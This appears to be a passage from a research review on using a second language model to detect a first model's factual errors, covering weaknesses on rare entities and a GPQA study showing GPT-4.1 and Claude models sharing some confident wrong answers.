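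### When the second model doesn't know

Neither study groups its questions by entity rarity. TriviaQA questions are mostly about things with many relevant documents, and SimpleQA questions are difficult but not sorted by how often their subjects appear in training text. Results on rare entities could be much worse, because the second model will often lack the fact too.

Suppose one model has learned that Orla Venning was born in Ludlow. A second model has not, and assigns a probability of 50% to London and 1% to Ludlow. If each name is a single token, CMP is 100 for the correct answer and 2 for "London", so the check would flag the correct answer and pass the wrong one. TU has the same weakness, since a model that correctly answers "Ludlow" differs from four others that answer "London".

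The opposite can happen if the second model spreads its guesses over hundreds of towns. It then gives both "Ludlow" and "London" a low probability, and the check flags every answer, right or wrong. In either case, if the second model hasn't learned the fact, its probabilities don't separate a rare correct answer from a wrong one.

### Confident errors that models share

Ding provides direct evidence that models from different developers share confident errors. The main data came from 53 students on a graduate course, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. Some of the questions were from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its GPQA results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every student who asked, even though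 the students wrote their own prompts.

Ding then asked three Claude models the questions, ten times each, and compared each model's most frequent answer with GPT-4.1's on 46 of them. To account for any shared preference for certain letters, Ding calculated the expected rate of matching wrong answers by shuffling each model's wrong letters among the questions both models missed, keeping the number of times it chose each letter the same.

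| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from shuffling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. When the models shared a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 gave its most frequent answer in 84% to 93% of attempts on average, and the Claude models did so in 70% to 87%. Asking either model again would therefore seldom have exposed the error.

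GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as a Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%), depending on the Claude model. It shared ten wrong answers with Haiku and ten with Sonnet, so between 34% and 45% of the shared answers in each pair were wrong.

These numbers are small, and the three comparisons overlap because all use the same GPT-4.1 errors. Faulty answer keys could also explain much of the excess. All four models missed six of the questions, and on one of these they all answered D when the key was B. Ding acknowledges that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. In the worst case, all six keys are wrong and the models agreed on the right answer each time. Removing these questions would leave 4 matches out of 9 for Haiku, 4 out of 8 for Sonnet and none out of 6 for Opus, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The shuffling also doesn't account for wrong options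 that are tempting because of their content.

A second model can therefore expose some of the first model's confident errors, but not the ones they share. Agreement between models was better evidence that a scholarly reference was real, since models seldom invent the same title. None of these studies measures how often two models give the same wrong answer about a rare entity when they have to supply the name themselves.
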